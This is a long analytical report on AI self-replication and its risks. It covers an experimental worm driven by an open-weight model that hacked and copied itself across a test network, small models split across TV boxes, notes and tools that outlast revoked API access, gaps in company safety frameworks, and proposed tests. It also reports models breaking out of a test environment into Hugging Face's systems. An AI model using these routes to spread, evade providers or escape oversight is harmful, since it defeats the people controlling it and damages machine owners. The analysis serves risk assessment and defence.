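Guan and colleagues conclude that providers' controls, even perfect ones, are "structurally irrelevant" to stopping a worm like this. That is true of the worm they built, which they kept from using any API keys it found to show this. But they add that if the controls are imperfect, a future worm could also use stolen keys and depend less on finding GPUs. Providers could therefore affect how far such a worm spreads on a network with few GPUs, even though they couldn't stop it on a network with plenty.

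The network was an easy target because every machine had a planted weakness and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, so the 62% is a poor guide to how much of a real company's network the worm would reach. But the experiment is strong evidence that replication can continue without a provider, and Palisade's demonstration with Qwen3.6-27B supports the same conclusion. Open-weight models have also improved since 2025.

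### What a better harness can supply

The model in this worm was far from the best available, and earlier evaluations had found models of its size too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues explain the different result by separating information from reasoning. Information is what the model remembers from training, plus what the harness gives it. Reasoning is the ability to draw conclusions from that information and decide what to do next. They suggest that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they remember fewer technical facts, and that a harness can make up for much of this by supplying the right facts when they are needed.

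The choir's agent, for example, may correctly identify the log file as the likely reason the disk is full but not recall how to limit the log's size. A harness that adds the right page of the manual to the prompt solves this. If the agent keeps attributing the fault to file permissions, the page about logs won't help unless something also makes it check the disk.

The best evidence for the researchers' explanation comes from three extra machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026. The model's training ended before then, so it could not have learned about them in training. The harness could look up published information about each flaw, and the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), compared with 44% of attempts on the main network. The machines differed, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the model's lack of prior knowledge clearly didn't hinder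 the worm much when it could look up the flaws.

Besides supplying facts, the harness checked that the worm had really finished each stage before it began the next, made it give up on plans that kept failing, and translated confusing error messages into plain advice. Small models are bad at this kind of noticing and judging. The experiment therefore shows that well-written software can supply some of the judgement, as well as the knowledge, that a small model lacks. It is weaker evidence that the small model reasons well by itself.

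The copying stage shows how much the software contributed. The model kept making syntax errors when it tried to install the worm on new machines. The researchers then wrote tools for the routine steps, and with them the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. The model still had to solve problems the tools didn't cover, because operating systems differ too much for one tool to work everywhere.

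The harness helped less with precise work. The worm identified the weakness in 82% of its attempts but took full control in only 44%. In two-thirds of the failures at this stage, it had chosen a suitable approach and then written faulty code or commands. A stronger model would probably have made fewer of these errors.

The worm partly made up for its errors by trying again, since when one copy failed on a machine, another could attempt it. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a difficult machine stays difficult, but many mediocre copies can still do some of what one capable agent would. This doesn't work when a failure uses up the resources needed for another attempt, as when an agent sends its last $100 to a fraudulent hosting company.

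A harness is also easy to share. The researchers put considerable work into writing theirs, but copying it takes almost no effort, and an agent that starts with a good harness doesn't need to be able to write one. Guan and colleagues argue that harness design now limits such agents more than the model does. They cite, among other evidence, Incalmo, an earlier system for testing network security that succeeded on 37 of 40 test networks after its developers redesigned the harness. But Incalmo used large closed models, so its success shows that the harness matters, not that a good one can replace a large model.

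### Small models on household devices

Few households own a data-centre GPU, so a replicator would have many more places to run if it could use cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman examined this case at Anthropic in several experiments, each covering a different part of the problem.

For the hardware experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, so they split the model across all 15, which together ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. 华尔街见闻 reports that the researchers did the splitting themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could set this up on its own.

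In the spreading test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It spread a different model with 8 billion parameters, not a copy of itself.

In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, said the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still didn't demonstrate what Anthropic's headline about self-replicating AI claimed. He objected that the researchers' own test software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

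The objection about the instructions matters for whether a model would start spreading on its own, but not for whether it can spread, and a criminal would give the same instructions. The objection about the missing login is more serious, because without a login the model didn't have to break in. In *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes like the ones Anthropic bought. Many badly protected devices therefore exist, but Kimwolf's success doesn't show that a small language model could find and enter them. Help from the test software would matter most if the software did part of the work of starting new copies, a step that often failed in Palisade's test.

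Kurtzer is right that nobody in the study saw a small model spread itself across cheap devices. The researchers acknowledge this in a statement quoted in Saxton (2026), *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". How much to infer from separate successes remains in dispute. The worm built by Guan and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence, because it combined break-ins with copying over many generations, but it needed data-centre GPUs to run its model.

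Saxton also tried a model small enough for one cheap device, a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that takes up 768 MB. It ran on a home computer with 4 GB of memory, with three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules and sensibly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one informal trial of a very small model. A 9-billion-parameter model like the one that handled eight of nine hardware types would do much better. But even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 4.5 GB, more than a TV box's entire memory, so a capable model has to be split into pieces to run on devices this cheap.

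### The forecast for the end of 2026

Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) explains how Zhou and Freeman reached their forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They tracked open models of up to 30 billion parameters on ECI, a general index of AI capability, and found that the models gained about 13.7 points a year. They took GLM-5.2's score as the level a model needs for the whole chain.

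On this trend, small models would gain about three points between the study's publication on 12 October and the end of the year, so the forecast implies that they were roughly three points short in October. At half that rate, they would close the gap in March 2027, so an error in the growth rate would move the date by only a few months.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the index predicts replication at all. As Huxiu notes, an ECI score does not measure how often an attack succeeds. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5 almost always broke in but never produced a working copy, so a model can be strong in general and still fail at one necessary step. A small model could match GLM-5.2's score through better mathematics or coding and still lose track of the task halfway through a copy. A small model with a lower score could also succeed if a developer trained it on the steps it gets wrong.

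### How far open models lag behind closed ones

A large open-weight model could help an agent long before small ones catch up, if it can do the steps the agent fails at.

One recent comparison suggests that open-weight models lag by about five months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without help, and restricted it to trusted partners. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, also has strong abilities of this kind. This estimate compares the dates of an announcement and a report rather than measuring both models on one scale, and it covers only one skill. Open models could be further behind or closer at earning money or keeping a server running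 for weeks.

Restricting Mythos Preview gave its partners time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Similarly, if only hosted models can do some step of replication, providers have a few months in which their controls can block that step. After that, any agent that can reach a machine large enough to run a comparable open-weight model has another way to do it.

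GLM-5.3 also has weaker safeguards. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, attackers using simple methods got around them 64% to 100% of the time, but the same methods never worked on the protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so they have an interest in this comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated the model's hacking abilities highly in its own assessment.

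A weak agent on a cheap device can't run a strong open-weight model itself, but it could rent access to one from a company that hosts it. The agent would still need an account and have to pay, so it would have replaced one provider with another. It would still be better off than an agent that relies on a closed model, because if it lost access at one company, it could get exactly the same model from another, while an agent that loses its account for a closed model may have to settle for a weaker one.

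If ten companies host a model that is good enough, and each independently turns the agent away 80% of the time, the agent still has an 89% chance that at least one accepts it. To cut this chance to 10%, each company would have to turn the agent away about 99% of the time. Companies that share warnings would do better than this calculation suggests, but a single company that doesn't check its customers can give the agent access even if the other nine refuse. Replicating agents would then tend to collect at that company, which would make it a valuable place for the authorities to intervene.

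### Help that outlasts access

A hosted model's help can also outlast the account used to pay for it. Suppose the choir's agent asks a strong model to write a short program that stops the log from filling the disk. The agent and all its copies can run that program for years without calling the model again. If the agent instead asks the strong model for a command each time the site goes down, the help ends when the account closes.

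Notes can have a large effect of this kind. In one of Anthropic's experiments, small models left notes for later copies of themselves about setting up a language model on a new device. Nolan reports that the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. No stronger model was involved, so a weak agent can produce some written help itself and pass it on to later copies.

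The small model gained nothing from access to Claude Opus 4.8 because it didn't know what to ask. Notes also get around this, because a new copy already has the solutions that earlier copies wrote down for common problems. It gets the advice even if it would never have recognised the problem. Notes from a stronger model might be better still, but nobody in the study tested this.

Under Crawley and Tanaka's growth rule, if half of all copies disappeared in each round, a population that succeeded at 45% of its attempts would shrink, while one that succeeded at 84% would grow by about a third per round. This example overstates the agents' growth because it assumes that setting up the model is the only step that can fail. But it shows that a text file could determine whether a population dies out or spreads, with no provider involved.

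Notes can also beat live help when access is unreliable. Suppose that calling a strong model would raise success on the same task to 90%, and that the agent falls back to 45% whenever access fails. If a is the share of attempts for which access works, live help does better than notes only when

0.90a + 0.45(1 − a) > 0.84,

which means that access has to work more than about 87% of the time. The 90% is invented. An agent with both would do better than with either, but it would lose little when its account closed.

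Tools are more dependable than notes because the weak model doesn't have to understand them. The installation tools in the worm experiment were of this kind, although people wrote them. But tools and notes cover only problems that somebody has already met. The choir's log program doesn't help when the site's security certificate expires, and notes about one kind of TV box may be wrong for another. So continuing help is most useful when conditions keep changing, for example when a hosting company alters its sign-up page or the owners of captured machines start to fight back.

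Training can carry over more general abilities. A developer can record a strong model at work and train a small one on the recordings, as Hemadri and colleagues did before their command-line tests. The small model keeps some of the skill in its weights and can apply it to problems that aren't in the recordings. This needn't take much computing power. Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that improved a 32-billion-parameter model's hacking performance by more than 40%, using methods such as better prompts and training on the model's own output. The experiment took eight hours on one H100 (a data-centre GPU) or the equivalent.

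If a provider closes an agent's account after three weeks, it ends any continuing help, but it cannot recover a tool, a file of notes or a set of training examples that the agent received on the first day. To prevent this, it has to refuse the original request. Requests for large amounts of training data can stand out, as they did when Anthropic traced the Chinese developers with thousands of fraudulent accounts, but a request for a clear installation guide looks like any other customer's.

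A short period of access to a hosted model might help an agent become independent. If the model helped it capture one GPU machine and install a good open-weight model there, the agent would have done the initial setup that the researchers did for their worm. The provider could then close the account without affecting the copies. No experiment has tested this sequence, and it would require the hosted model to help with a break-in, the step providers are most likely to refuse.

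### How much each substitute covers, and at what cost

The substitutes differ in how much of the hosted model's help they can replace.

| Substitute | What it covers | Hardware | Speed | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on captured GPU machines | Every step of spreading, on an undefended test network | A data-centre GPU for each running model | About five days to reach half of 33 machines | Owners of the machines, network defenders |
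| Better harness | Much of the missing knowledge and some judgement, but not precise coding | None beyond what the model needs | Slower, since each action takes several model calls | Nobody new |
| Small model on household devices | Single steps so far | 15 TV boxes for one 26-billion-parameter model | 71–150 hours to set up one copy | Internet providers, device owners |
| Open-weight model rented from another company | Whatever that model can do | A small server | As fast as any hosted model | The company that hosts it |
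| Tools, notes or training from earlier help | Problems that recur, and with training some new ones | None for tools and notes | Immediate | The original provider, but only at the time of the request |

Only the worm that used captured GPU machines has completed the whole process without an outside provider, and it also had a very good harness. A rented open-weight model can do all the reasoning, but the agent then depends on another company. A harness or a file of notes improves a small model's performance, but neither works without a model.

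The worm was slower than ordinary worms because it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. WannaCry, which used a fixed attack, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. The AI worm first spread at a roughly constant rate of about three machines a day, then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. Its spread didn't accelerate as it made more copies, as it would in simple models of replication, although a network of 33 machines may be too small to show acceleration. The shared pool of GPUs may have made the worm faster than it would have been with only the machines it had captured.

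Five days is still only half the median time companies take to detect an intruder, according to the figure Palisade cites. The researchers did not try to hide the worm, and it left consistent traces that defenders could look for. An attacker could try to remove those traces, but heavy use of an expensive GPU is harder to hide from people waiting to use it.

On TV boxes the delays are much longer. At 0.39 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer takes about 85 minutes, so a group of 15 boxes could write about 17 such answers a day, while the agent in the earlier cost example needed 100. Huxiu gives 71 to 150 hours (three to six days) for one complete setup at this speed, which corresponds to about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens.

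The group is also fragile, because each box holds a different piece of the model and the model stops if any box goes offline. If each box is online 99% of the time, all 15 are online together 86% of the time. At 95%, this falls to 46%. Spare copies of the pieces would help but would need more boxes.

Even a very large number of household devices provides little computing power. The researchers estimate that two million of them, as many as Kimwolf infected, could run about 133,000 copies of the model but would together match only about 40 H100s. One H100 therefore provides about as much computing power as 50,000 TV boxes. An agent that wanted to think quickly would do far better to capture one GPU server than thousands of TV boxes, though the boxes are attractive because hardly anyone looks after them.

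Internet providers may be best placed to notice a household replicator. Stanciuc reports that a model spreading between TV boxes would send large files between devices that normally have no reason to communicate. A provider could detect these transfers and quarantine the customers whose devices sent them. Downloading the weights from a public site would avoid these transfers, but a TV box that suddenly downloads several gigabytes is also unusual. The slow spread gives defenders time to act. If the population doubled every four days, it would take about 12 weeks to grow from one device to two million, and a provider that spotted it in the sixth week would have about 1,500 devices to deal with.

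## Where the danger threshold lies and how to test for it

AI companies usually set danger thresholds based on what a single model can do. They test each new model before release and have to add protections if it reaches a certain level. This approach suits a weight-based replicator, which carries all of its ability with it, but is much less suited to an agent that calls other models. The same small model might die out without an API account, spread with one, and keep spreading after losing it.

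### Three candidate thresholds

A threshold for replication could measure any of these:

- Own ability is how well the replicating model does in its harness when it can't call another model and has never had help from one.
- Reachable ability is how well the strongest model the agent can currently use would do if it ran the whole task itself. The agent's own model counts, so an agent without an account has a reachable ability equal to its own ability.
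- Retained ability is how well the agent would do if every provider closed its accounts today. It includes any tools, notes or training the agent got from a stronger model, and any open-weight model it already runs on machines it controls.

"How well" can mean the chance that an attempt produces a working copy. If each success adds one copy and a quarter of all copies disappear each round, as in the earlier example, the population grows only when that chance is above 25%. A good measure of danger should therefore be above 25% for agents that would spread and below 25% for agents that would die out.

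### Three cases

The table applies the three measures to estimates from Palisade's results. The last column is what the agent would probably achieve.

| Case | Own ability | Reachable ability | Retained ability | Likely success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B with a paid account for Claude Opus 4.6 | 19% | 81% | 19% | 21–53% |
| The same agent after the provider revokes its key | 19% | 19% | 38% | 38% |
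| Qwen3.6-27B with no account | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With the paid account, Qwen's success depends on how often access, the provider's safeguards and the handover let a call through. At 53%, the population grows quickly, but a threshold based on Qwen's own ability would not indicate danger. At 21%, the population shrinks, but a threshold based on the ability Qwen can reach through the API would still indicate danger.

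The 38% in the second case is the earlier estimate for a Qwen agent whose helpers always start. It assumes that Opus wrote a reliable start-up script before the provider revoked the key. Of the three measures, only retained ability would then show that the population can still grow. Without the script, all three fall to 19%, and revoking the key stops the population from growing.

Qwen3.6-27B is the easy case. It is above 25% on every measure, and no provider can change that.

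All three measures can also fail at once. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 each score 33% alone, but about 54% together when they divide the work well. If 40% of copies disappeared in each round, the Qwen agent would count as harmless on all three measures, even though its population would grow with GPT-5.4's help. A threshold therefore has to apply to the combination of agent and helper.

Let P be the agent's success rate while access works, R its retained ability, a the share of attempts for which access works, and d the share of copies lost per round. The population grows when aP + (1 − a)R is greater than d. If R is below d and P is above it, this means

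a > (d − R) / (P − R).

If Qwen's handovers to Opus always succeed, access has to work for only about 17% of attempts. If half of the handovers fail, access has to work for about 80%. (Both figures use the unrounded rates.) A provider would find the population with failing handovers much easier to stop, even though the model, account and helper are the same.

The provider's decisions determine whether the population grows or dies out only when R is below d and P is above it. If both are below d, the population dies out even with an account. If both are above d, as they are once Qwen has the script, the provider can slow the population's growth but can't make it shrink.

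### How company frameworks treat replication

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a package of stronger security and misuse protections. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster preparation but no automatic protections. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought that abilities at that level required ASL-3. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that version 3.0 dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds altogether in February 2026.

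Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, doesn't restore it. Its four thresholds cover known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

One critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* found the 2024 change unsettling and complained that Anthropic hadn't explained it. The changelog does give a reason, but it doesn't specify what level of replication ability would be worrying. The change may have reduced protection only slightly, because Anthropic has since adopted ASL-3 protections in response to weapons risks. Those protections make the weights harder to steal, which helps against a weight-based replicator. But their classifiers are designed to detect requests for help with weapons, so they probably wouldn't stop an agent that asks how to repair a server.

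OpenAI's first framework tracked replication under the category "model autonomy". Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to a list of research categories, which the company studies but doesn't use to hold back a release. OpenAI's reason was that its understanding of the threat wasn't mature enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company can't protect itself by preparing only for attacks it can describe in detail, especially for replication.

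OpenAI's definition also sets a high threshold. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must do this without abilities that another category tracks, such as advanced hacking. Ten thousand copies that fund themselves through small scams would probably not qualify. METR's 2023 threshold would include them, because it requires that a system can multiply but sets no minimum level of harm.

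A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The top tier is for models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and one of its examples is acquiring resources "against active countermeasures". Qwen3.6-27B is far below that tier but has already copied itself in a third of its runs against Palisade's targets, which had no active countermeasures.

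Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has no level for replication either. It covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment, and adds an early-warning level for models that are good at stealth and at understanding their own situation. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company widened its rules to cover models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. A replicating agent would be an example, but the rules tie this concern to models that can greatly speed up AI research, and a small model can copy itself long before it can do that.

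Thresholds for hacking catch some replicators indirectly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target the company. Experts quoted in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) thought the models might have crossed one of OpenAI's own limits. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. That threshold would be relevant to an agent that spreads by breaking into well-defended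 machines, but it wouldn't cover BobClaw, which rents its server with Alice's login.

### Whether the frameworks count help from other models

None of the three companies sets a threshold for what a weak model can do with a stronger one's help, but two come close in their testing rules. OpenAI tests models with the best harnesses available and includes agent systems as well as single models. Google DeepMind adds harnesses, extra computing power and "other augmentations" to estimate what people will build with a model. A second model could count as an augmentation, but the rule doesn't mention second models.

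When company safety policies mention other companies' models, it is mostly as a reason to accept more risk. Google DeepMind reasons that if similar models are already public with few protections, releasing its own adds little danger. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic allows a similar argument but requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role. This reasoning makes sense when one model can replace another, but not when a replicator combines two models. In that case, each company can truthfully report that its own model falls below the danger threshold, even though nobody has tested the two together.

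The companies' rules on weapons already include a suitable method. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. A replication threshold could similarly be based on how much more often a weak agent copies itself when it can call the new model.

### What current tests let an agent call

Replication tests rarely give the agent a stronger model to consult. In Palisade's test, no model could call a stronger one. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face unprompted, so at least some could reach services outside the test. Guan and colleagues ruled out API keys, and most of the analysis of RepliBench's API-only variant remains unpublished.

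Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a scenario in which the agent faces a continuing threat of termination. This changes the agent's reason to replicate, but not the help available to it.

The exception is Zhou and Freeman's experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 as the helper. It used only one small model and one helper, so it can't show whether a better harness or a slightly better small model would have benefited from the help. Published tests therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what open-weight models can do alone and what abilities hosted models would put within an agent's reach, but very little about what the two can do together or what an agent could still do after its API access is cut off.

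### A test that would separate the candidates

A better test would run the same agent, with the same harness and the same contained network, under four conditions.

| Condition | What the agent can call | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | Nothing | Own ability |
| Open-weight help | Larger open-weight models on the researchers' servers | Help that remains available if every closed model refuses |
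| Guarded help | A hosted model through an ordinary account, with all its safeguards on | Help that a real agent would get |
| Access cut midway | The same hosted model, until the researchers revoke the key without warning | Dependence on the provider, and retained ability |

The researchers should also run the hosted model alone to measure the agent's reachable ability. If the agent does equally well with and without guarded help, its own ability decides the outcome. If open-weight help works as well as guarded help, closed-model providers aren't the barrier. The most informative comparison is between the agent's performance after its API access is cut and its performance with no calls at all. Revoking keys works if the two are equal, but if the agent still does much better after the cut, the provider acted too late.

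The timing of the cutoff matters because an agent that loses access after an hour has had little time to collect tools and notes. Researchers could cut off access in some runs after an hour, in some after the first working copy, and in others after several days. They would have to cut off all copies at once and then count new ones, since existing copies might keep running for a while without being able to reproduce.

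Testers should also record why each call fails. A closed account, a refusal, a badly written request and a wrong answer all lower the success rate, but they need different remedies. OpenAI tests dangerous abilities on versions of its models that almost never refuse. This is the right way to measure what a model could contribute in the worst case, but it overstates the help an agent would get from an ordinary account. Testing with both these versions and the ordinary ones would show how much the safeguards reduce that help.

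The provider has to know about the test, and this can distort the result. Its staff might exempt the account, which would make the safeguards look weaker than they are, or watch it unusually closely, which would make the safeguards look stronger. To limit this, the provider could leave the account in its normal review queue under an unremarkable name and tell only a few people who owns it.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Researchers need about 27 runs per condition to detect a rise from 19% to 53% with the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). They would need more than 500 per condition to detect a rise from 19% to 26%, but even that small a rise could determine whether a population grows. Palisade ran over 1,000 experiments in total, so the larger test is feasible for one agent and one helper.

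### The tests eggsyntax proposes

*Personality Self-Replicators* proposes a series of tests for a leading model in a harness such as OpenClaw:

1. Can the agent build a hosting service that would be hard for anyone to shut down?
2. If such a service already exists, can the agent open an account there, pay for it and get itself running?
3. Can it stay running and active for a week?
4. How often does it try to do this, across a range of personalities?
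5. Can it make further copies beyond the first, and does it tend to?

The post separates building the service from using it because a person might build one for profit. Its example is Moltbunker, a project that advertised encrypted agent hosting with no central operator. eggsyntax thought Moltbunker was probably a cryptocurrency scam but expected a working equivalent within a year or so.

These questions cover paying for a server and staying active for a week, which most laboratory tests leave out. The fourth also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do. Palisade measured only what agents can do, but cites a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. An agent that rarely tries to replicate is less likely to spread by accident, but that gives little protection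 when a person has told it to spread.

The current tests can't distinguish between the three candidates because they don't vary which models the agent can call. Researchers could fix this by running the week-long test under the four conditions above. With 27 runs per condition, the 108 runs would cost about $23,000 even if every agent spent $30 a day. The tests of payment and hosting would need imitation services so that an agent couldn't defraud a real company or escape onto a real server.

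### Who could act

If an agent's own ability decides the outcome, the organisation that publishes the model's weights has the best chance to prevent harm, and it has to act before release. OpenAI says in its framework that tests of a model with published weights should include further training, since anyone who downloads the model can train it. The strongest objection to relying on publishers is that withholding a useful model takes it away from everyone, while a replicator can use a similar model from another publisher. A regulator could apply the same rule to all publishers, but laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation may not cover small models. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which is reasonable in general but could exempt the publisher of the kind of model a replicator would carry.

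If the danger threshold depends on the abilities an agent can reach through APIs, the main responsibility falls on providers, which can refuse requests and close accounts. Agents can move to another provider, so strict checks at one company may inconvenience its customers without stopping a replicator. Close monitoring is also expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its own training and evaluation runs took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. If customers had to pay a similar surcharge, an ordinary agent that costs $30 a day would cost up to $6 more per day.

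That money pays for a faster response. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. By comparison, thieves have used stolen API keys for weeks. A provider can't easily apply OpenAI's internal standard to millions of customers, because pausing an agent whenever staff are unsure would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. It could reserve fast pauses for accounts that already show several signs of replication.

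When an account seems to belong to an agent, payment firms could cut off its money and demand better identification. This works for cards, but eggsyntax suspects that agents could move to new cryptocurrency tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. The measures would also affect people who let a legitimate agent pay their bills. A payment firm can see that an agent is spending money, which is legal, but has little evidence of what the agent intends.

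If the danger threshold depends on the ability an agent retains after losing API access, closing its account comes too late, and server hosts and the owners of captured machines have to do most of the work of stopping it. eggsyntax suggests that hosts look for servers that call model providers frequently. Many ordinary web applications do this too, so suspending these servers automatically would harm many customers. Once the agent runs its own model, it no longer needs to make these calls, and the host has to look for unexplained heavy processing instead.

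Removing copies one machine at a time can fail even with great effort. eggsyntax gives the example of Emotet, a malicious program. Police from eight countries seized its servers in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

Under OpenAI's policy proposal, governments would require developers, providers, the companies that deploy models, and users to secure the systems they each control. This is a sensible starting point because each group can act on something the others can't. But it leaves a gap for mixed replicators, since nobody controls the combination of one company's open-weight model with another company's hosted one. A regulator could assign responsibility for the combination to providers by requiring them to test each new hosted model with a few standard weak agents before release.

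The main objection to testing pairs is the number of combinations. Ten small models and ten hosted ones make 100 pairs, or 2,700 runs at 27 per pair, and the list of models changes every month. Testing each new hosted model with only three standard agents would take 81 runs. The regulator would have to replace those agents regularly, because even if a small model gains nothing from calling a hosted one this year, its successor may be able to write useful queries.
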